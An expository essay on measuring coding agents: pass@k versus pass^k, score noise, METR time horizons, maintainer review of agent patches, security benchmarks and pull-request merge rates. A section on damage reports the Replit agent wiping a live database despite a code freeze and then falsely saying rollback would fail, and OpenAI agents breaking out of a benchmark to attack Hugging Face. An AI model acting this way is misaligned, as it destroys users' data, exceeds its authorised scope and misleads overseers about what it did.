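Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly, and both solve 80% on average. The steady agent solves the same eight tasks every time, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

Two measures separate them. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

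pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Averaged over the ten tasks, five attempts give:

| Agent | Average score | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

A user who can reliably recognise a correct patch is better off with the erratic agent, because they can rerun it until it produces one. A user who can't will get a wrong patch one time in five, without being able to predict when. The steady agent fails just as often, but a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

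In practice p is unknown, so researchers run each task n times, count the c successes and use these estimates:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six runs and four successes, 4 of the 20 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20%. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

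Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k gives results that are too high on average. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task and attempts it twice, the true chance of two successes is 25%. In this case, (c/n)^k gives 0%, 25% or 100%, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which averages 37.5%. The proper estimate gives 100% when both runs succeed and 0% otherwise, which averages 25%.

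Real agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, it would succeed in all of five attempts on 34% of the tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task, that figure would be 3%. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore recurred on the same tasks. However, METR runs each task only six times, and a task with a 90% success rate passes all six runs 53% of the time, so some tasks that appeared always solved may sometimes fail.

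### How far a score moves by itself

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token.

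Many individual tasks can change outcome between runs even when the score's standard deviation is only 1.5 points, because gains and losses mostly cancel out. For example, if task outcomes vary independently, an agent would have that standard deviation if it had a 50% chance of solving each of 225 of Verified's 500 tasks and always got the same result on the other 275. Two runs of that agent would disagree on about 112 tasks, yet their scores would usually be within about four points of each other. The real number of unstable tasks could be lower, since a shared problem such as a slow server can also move the score.

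### Memory, time limits and the harness

The computer that runs the agent also affects the score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting shut down a task's container (its isolated environment) as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

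Crashes account for only part of this. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but didn't significantly change the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut these failures by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Without a limit, the agent could install large packages or run test suites that need a lot of memory.

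The memory limit can also favour one model over another. In a statistics task, some models first install the usual Python data packages and, if the limit is tight, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the calculation themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

SWE-bench was less sensitive to memory. On 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory added 1.54 points. Time limits matter in some setups. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, possibly because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it didn't measure this. It recommends doubting any lead of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

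Differences between harnesses look much larger on public leaderboards than in Liu and Han's controlled comparison, where swapping the harness mattered little more than rerunning the same one. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores run from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode, with margins of error below 3 points where the leaderboard gives them. The entries come from nine organisations, which may have chosen different effort settings or tuned their harnesses to this kind of task. The 22-point range is therefore good evidence that leaderboard entries measure whole systems, but weaker evidence that a user would gain 22 points by switching harness. Gorinova and colleagues work at Tessl, which builds software for coding agents and so has an interest in the view that such software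 matters.

Rewording the request barely changed average scores in the experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues. Many individual tasks could still have changed from pass to fail if about as many changed from fail to pass.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR pays people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than the people.

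METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls off. For GPT-5, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. So accepting one failure in five instead of one in two makes the tasks five and a half times shorter. Those two values give a b of about 0.81. If the curve held all the way down, GPT-5's horizon would be about nine minutes at 90% success and 30 seconds at 99%.

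METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 99% success at any task length.

Horizons have grown much longer since GPT-5. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, so if the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly five hours.

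Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain, partly because few people have done the long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take over eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Even with the larger set, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, as METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

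ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human times. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated speed of improvement is more reliable than any single horizon.

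The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks barely got harder for AI as human time rose from two to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes and 90% horizon of nine minutes both fall in this flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way.

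### Work without quick feedback

METR's horizon tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed for the human baseline were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for a maintainer.

The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. Models did worse than people at one of these, scoring philosophical arguments. In another, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet it also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The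 two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design could clear the bar without being useful or the ratings covered different models. Either way, models seem to be improving on this work from a much lower starting point than on coding.

Some failures happen because the agent misunderstands the purpose of the task. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to its abilities. The model still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

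OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

Agents seem to do such work reliably only on much shorter tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' internal data with 80% horizons reconstructed from a general capability score. For September's leading models, the reconstructed horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

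The size of that gap is doubtful. METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours, and its own November figure is about the same length at only 50% success, so the reconstructed figure is probably much too high. With the rough estimate of five hours instead, the gap with OpenAI's internal horizon shrinks from 133 times to about 25. Impossible requests could explain some of the remaining gap. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign can't be done as described, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But users make impossible requests too, so the internal figures may still be the better guide to how often an agent will do what someone asks.

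### When an agent damages something else

Repeated runs and time horizons don't measure how much damage a failure does. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

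When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had acted without permission and wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. It also wrote that rolling the database back wouldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried it and it worked. If he had believed that false statement, it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. The agent's explanation that it panicked is poor evidence of what went wrong, since a model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done.

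Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but can't edit. The code freeze had been only a sentence in the agent's prompt, and no software enforced it. A separate database protects the live data even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

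A year later, OpenAI's agents went much further outside their task when they broke out of a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

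That is a large improvement on this test, but the figures come from the company's own launch announcement, and a score of zero doesn't mean the behaviour is gone. A model with a true rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero in 100 independent runs. Astra may also have recognised the situation, since the incident was public.

Neither incident can be turned into a rate without knowing how many sessions gave an agent the chance to do similar damage. One deleted database in 10,000 such sessions would be alarming, while one in 100 million would make agents safer than many human administrators. Public cases are also a skewed sample, because users post about disasters but rarely about uneventful sessions, and a company may prefer to keep its own losses quiet. A growing number of reports could simply mean that more people use agents.

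Testing can supply the missing total number of runs, but rare damage takes many runs to find. If an agent destroys something once in 10,000 sessions, a tester would need about 30,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A team of 100 developers who each start ten sessions a day would reach that number in 30 working days.

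## What reviewers find in code that passes its tests

Maintainers usually read a patch before merging it, and they can reject code that passes every test. Sometimes they find a bug that the tests missed. Other times the code works but duplicates an existing function or ignores the project's conventions. A user who only wants working software may not care about a duplicated function, so a rejection rate means little without the reasons for the rejections.

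### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state at the time of the original issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. It made it easier for the agents' patches to pass review by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to insist on new tests.

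Reviewers' decisions depend partly on taste, so METR also had maintainers review 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept an agent's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points below before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

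The adjustment is a special case of the earlier formula for test scores, S = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, with maintainers in place of tests. The chance b of rejecting a good patch is 32%. If maintainers never accept a bad patch, a is zero and p = S/0.68. But if they accept one bad patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% gives

p = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%,

so the adjustment may flatter the agents. The 68% is also uncertain, which METR's error margins leave out. With 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and the 50% in the example could then be anywhere from 62% down to 42%.

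METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This sample is too small to show that the rate is lower than the 16.4% of tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 19%.

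The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so these figures can't show whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

The evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and maintainer acceptance is growing is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than the score.

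METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are extrapolations, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. The eight-minute figure also seems to rest on unadjusted maintainer decisions. Only 68% of merged human patches passed by that standard, so a 50% success rate is hard to reach.

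The study has other limits, most of which METR points out. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on each pull request. The issues were old, and a maintainer may have recognised a patch the project had merged, which would raise the human baseline and lower the agents' adjusted scores. All the agents' patches came from one harness, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

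### Bugs or bad style?

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some patches didn't properly fix the issue, and others fixed it but broke something else. Both are false passes, like those that stronger tests have exposed on the same benchmark. In the other cases with a recorded reason, the maintainer objected to the code's quality, for example because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards.

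The reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. On many tasks where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

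Maintainers can be fussy, and inelegant code isn't necessarily wrong. They rejected 32% of the human patches but rated the human patches, on average, 90% of the way to a mergeable state. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, which a patch met if the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches reached 80%. Under this standard, the unadjusted gap between maintainers and tests fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Most of the gap therefore came from patches that needed real work rather than from minor objections, though some of that work may have been restructuring code that already behaved correctly.

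In an earlier and smaller METR study, from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The issues had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the human patches averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

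They looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 11 | 1 |
| Inadequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems | 7 | 2 |

Three of the four passing patches did what the issue asked. In one, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of text without splitting an emoji in half. Its version behaved like the human-written one but repeated the work of an existing function in the project, and it lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average for the four patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for a typical task. These are rough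 guesses by people who hadn't written the original code.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests. In the March study, METR told its reviewers to overlook this problem, so a maintainer who insisted on tests would probably have accepted even fewer patches.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with newer models. The closest substitutes are benchmarks where experts decide in advance what would stop them from merging a patch.

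*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria check whether the code behaves correctly, whether the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as they should, and whether the patch changes only what it needs to. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the weighted criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. Language models judge the criteria that ordinary software can't check.

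In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on them, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, compared with 53.3%, and Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%, compared with 47.6%. Copying probably did little to raise the version 1.1 scores, because that version gave zero to runs it flagged for consulting a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

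A low score here doesn't necessarily mean faulty code. In one C++ task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the project. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. Users currently see the same text either way, but this fails a blocker, so the patch scores zero. The reviewer objected that the message would split in two if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING` writes. The request did say to use the function for every warning, so the objection is more than a matter of taste.

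*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports higher scores on 100 change requests written by engineers, again with blockers for anything a maintainer would refuse to merge. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores include partial credit, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full marks in all five runs. Pigott chose tasks that current models found hard, and Cognition also wanted difficult ones, so neither benchmark shows whether maintainers would still reject half of the passing patches on ordinary issues.

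### Requirements from code review

Some of what reviewers ask for can itself become a test. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, built 303 tasks in 75 Python projects as follows:

1. Find a review comment on a real pull request that asks for something beyond the fix itself, such as keeping an old interface working. Discard requests about formatting, naming or documentation.
2. Have a language model find a suitable place in another project and introduce a bug there.
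3. Write one test for the bug and a separate test for the reviewer's requirement.
4. Confirm that one natural repair passes the first test but fails the second, and that another repair passes both.

In one task, a function that exports tables to the statistics program Stata silently accepts data types it can't handle. According to the issue, it should raise an explicit error instead. The added requirement is that the error message must name the type.

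He and colleagues gave four models both the issue and the requirement. The models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34.3%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, broke it in 67 of 227. Fussy style requests can't explain this, because step 1 removes most of them and the agents had the requirement in writing. The requirements came from other projects, though, so the result shows how often agents miss a second instruction, not how often these projects' maintainers would have rejected the patches.

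A broken requirement can also go unnoticed because other code happens to compensate for it. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes an agent that removed a part of a compiler's interface that the written specification required. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere caught the resulting error, but the missing part would make later work on the compiler harder.

### Working code with security holes

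Security flaws are errors of behaviour, even though ordinary use may never reveal them. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports files in the YAML data format. It wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because its YAML reader creates whatever type of object the uploaded file specifies, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same reader.

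That task comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench) by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), which has 450 tasks in seven languages. It follows SusVibes, an earlier Python benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025). They built SusVibes from 186 features that programmers had once written with a vulnerability and later repaired. They removed each feature from its project, asked an agent to write it from a description that didn't mention the flaw, and ran separate functional and security tests. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran SusVibes with newer models and averaged the results over three harnesses.

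| Benchmark | Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude Sonnet 4 (SWE-agent) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 71% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% | 70% |
| SusVibes | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| LSCBench | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
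| LSCBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure rate on LSCBench, 25.1%. Newer models complete many more of these tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but their working solutions are almost as likely to contain a security hole.

Both benchmarks consist of features that somebody had already written insecurely, so the original human code would score zero on the security tests. The benchmarks measure how often agents avoid a mistake that people have made. The last column therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of all agent-written patches are insecure, or that agents write less secure code than people do.

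The flaws can be subtle. In a SusVibes task from Django, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a password check that returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The secure version does extra work first so that every response takes about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker can work out which usernames exist by measuring response times.

Security experts who read 120 failed runs for Wu and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Memorized code can therefore hurt a model's performance on LSCBench, even though it helps on SWE-bench.

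Agents also avoided some weaknesses much more often than others. Across the six models, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were both functional and secure, compared with less than 1% for tasks in which the program had to withhold information. A careful programmer can add memory-safety checks, such as confirming that an index lies within a list, without knowing what the software is for. Withholding the right information requires knowing who may see what, and the requests didn't include this. Some failures on those tasks are therefore closer to a gap in the specification than to careless coding.

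### Would better instructions solve it?

METR thinks that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems its reviewers found, though neither of its studies tested this. Other researchers have compared agents with and without an extra instruction:

| Benchmark | Model | Added instruction | Functional | Functional and compliant or secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gate | GPT-5.5 | The reviewer's requirement | 75.6% → 74.9% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
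| SWE-Gate | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The reviewer's requirement | 70.0% → 66.7% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| SWE-Gate | GPT-5.4-mini | The reviewer's requirement | 71.6% → 61.7% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | A sentence asking for secure code | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| LSCBench | GLM-5.3 | A sentence asking for secure code | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| LSCBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A sentence asking for secure code | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
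| SusVibes | Claude Sonnet 4 | The type of weakness to avoid | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |

Instructions helped every model in the table, some of them a great deal. The gain on SusVibes is small partly because those agents started with a general reminder about security. Each figure comes from a single attempt per task, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

On SWE-Gate, stating the requirement reduced the share of working patches that broke it from 49% to 34%. The agents can't be blamed much for the 49%, because nobody had told them that the error message must name the data type, and OpenAI's auditors would probably call a test for that overly strict. Breaking the requirement after it was stated is harder to excuse. Stating it may also mean that fewer bugs get fixed, since every model on SWE-Gate fixed somewhat fewer when it had a second requirement to meet.

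Style instructions probably also help only up to a point. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, and the best models still score under 50% on its latest version. Its criteria also cover behaviour, so the low scores may not be due to style alone.

Asking a model for quality or security in general terms also doesn't give it rules that nobody has written down. With the reminder, three of the four models that Wu and colleagues tested produced working and secure code on about half of the tasks involving memory safety, file paths or unsafe data formats. They still nearly always failed when the task depended on which data the program should withhold or which internet addresses it should refuse.

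## What happens when agents are used in real projects

The patches in METR's blind review addressed issues that the projects had closed long before. On live projects, developers choose which jobs to give an agent, maintainers choose what to merge, and mistakes stay in the code until somebody finds them. Researchers have studied agents' use on live projects by collecting their pull requests, comparing projects before and after adopting an agent, and running experiments with developers.

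### How often maintainers merge agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence on pull requests comes from one dataset, AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching GitHub for traces that five agents leave, such as a bot's account name or a branch name starting with "codex/". Their paper *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports 456,535 pull requests up to June 2025, and their *AIDev* (2026) reports 932,791 in a later version.

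The first study compared 7,122 agent pull requests from popular projects with a sample of 6,628 human ones, mostly from the same projects. The third column below leaves out pull requests that were still open.

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Merged, as a share of closed | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% | 3.9 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% | 0.3 hours |
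| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% | 17.2 hours |

These rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes. Copilot is well behind Devin in the first column and slightly ahead in the third, because nearly 30% of its pull requests were still waiting for a decision. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) included only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, and found rates of 68.0% for Copilot and 61.6% for Devin. The Claude Code row is based on only 101 pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 Claude Code pull requests and found that maintainers had merged 83.8% of them.

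Merge rates also vary by type of task. Maintainers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of people's. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests but only 8% of people's, which raises Codex's average. Without documentation, its merge rate would be about 59% and the human rate about 77%, so the gap would grow from 11.5 percentage points to 18. The agents did worst, relative to people, on features, bug fixes and performance improvements.

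A merge doesn't show that anyone checked the code carefully. Half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within 18 minutes, and 58.2% of all agent pull requests had no recorded review. But so did 75.3% of human pull requests, and a developer who asked an agent for a change may have read it before opening the pull request.

### Users choose the tasks and what to submit

A merge rate depends on both the agent and the people who use it. Copilot opens its pull request before it does the work, so its failures remain visible. Developers mostly run Claude Code and Cursor on their own computers, where they can discard bad work before anyone else sees it.

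Suppose two agents each write 100 patches, 50 of them good, and maintainers merge all the good ones and no others. If users submit everything from the first agent, its merge rate is 50%. If users of the second agent discard 30 of its bad patches and submit the other 70, its merge rate is 71%, which makes it look much better even though the agents are equally good.

The choice of tasks can bias the comparison with people in either direction. Developers may give agents small, well-specified jobs and keep the hard ones, which makes agents look better than they are. They may also try agents on speculative jobs they would never have done themselves and lose interest in the result, which makes agents look worse. Comparing agents and people within the same project removes differences between projects, but not differences between the tasks each is given.

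### Why maintainers reject or accept a change

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from AIDev. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had a workflow reason, such as a duplicate or an abandoned pull request, and 33.1% showed no reason. Clear failures accounted for 48% of Codex's rejections and 24% of Devin's, so Devin's code was at fault less often than its low merge rate suggests.

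Maintainers' acceptance of a change can be just as uninformative. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues studied 1,262 changes in which agents claimed to make software faster or more efficient. Of the changes that had been closed, maintainers merged 57%. The merge rate rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests the project had already merged. The researchers found no comparable difference in the kind of fix, its description, its tests or its measurements.

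They then ran 30 merged patches that included a test change. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. A performance fix is normally supposed to leave results unchanged, though a change in behaviour isn't always a mistake, and 30 is a small sample. These patches had passed the project's tests and whatever review they received.

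In one merged pull request in the dataset, Devin claimed to have cut a calendar function's running time from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a tighter time limit for the new test, and another approved the change. The first maintainer merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

### Reverts, repairs and surviving lines

Mistakes that get past review may be repaired later. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which undo an earlier change. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate.

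These figures are rough. Kraishan looked for reverts in the messages of later changes to each pull request's most-changed file, so the count could include reverts of other people's work on that file. The comparison with human pull requests is also rough because at least 45% of the Codex pull requests came from projects that contributed no human ones, and those projects may revert less often regardless of who wrote the code.

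In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific change made by an agent or a person. They selected fixes that touched the same file within 30 days, then used a language model to judge whether each one repaired the earlier change. The model's positive judgements were right about 90% of the time. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

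That ratio may be too high. The candidate fixes came from AIDev, which aims to collect all the agents' pull requests but has only a sample of people's. People make most of the repairs to human code, so the search probably missed more repairs to human code than to agent code. The same problem affects the finding that agents made 69.6% of the repairs to their own work.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but they made corrections to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. The repair burden was about 6% greater for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of merges that weren't reviewed. Weaker projects may both skip reviews and produce more bugs, so this doesn't prove that reviews would have prevented the repairs.

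The result for corrective changes depends on how researchers identify them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran five published designs on one dataset and found that changing one choice could change the result of each. Using Xia and Miller's design, they also found no overall difference, but the higher rate of corrections depended on how they classified changes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and reported a kappa of 0.94 on 100 changes that one of them labelled.

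Treating lines of code as independent can also create an apparent difference between agent and human code. An analysis that does this counts a maintainer's decision to reformat a 400-line file as 400 decisions. Under this assumption, 15 of Rahman and colleagues' 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, no more than randomly assigned labels would produce. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, but this is weak evidence of quality because developers also leave code alone when nobody uses it.

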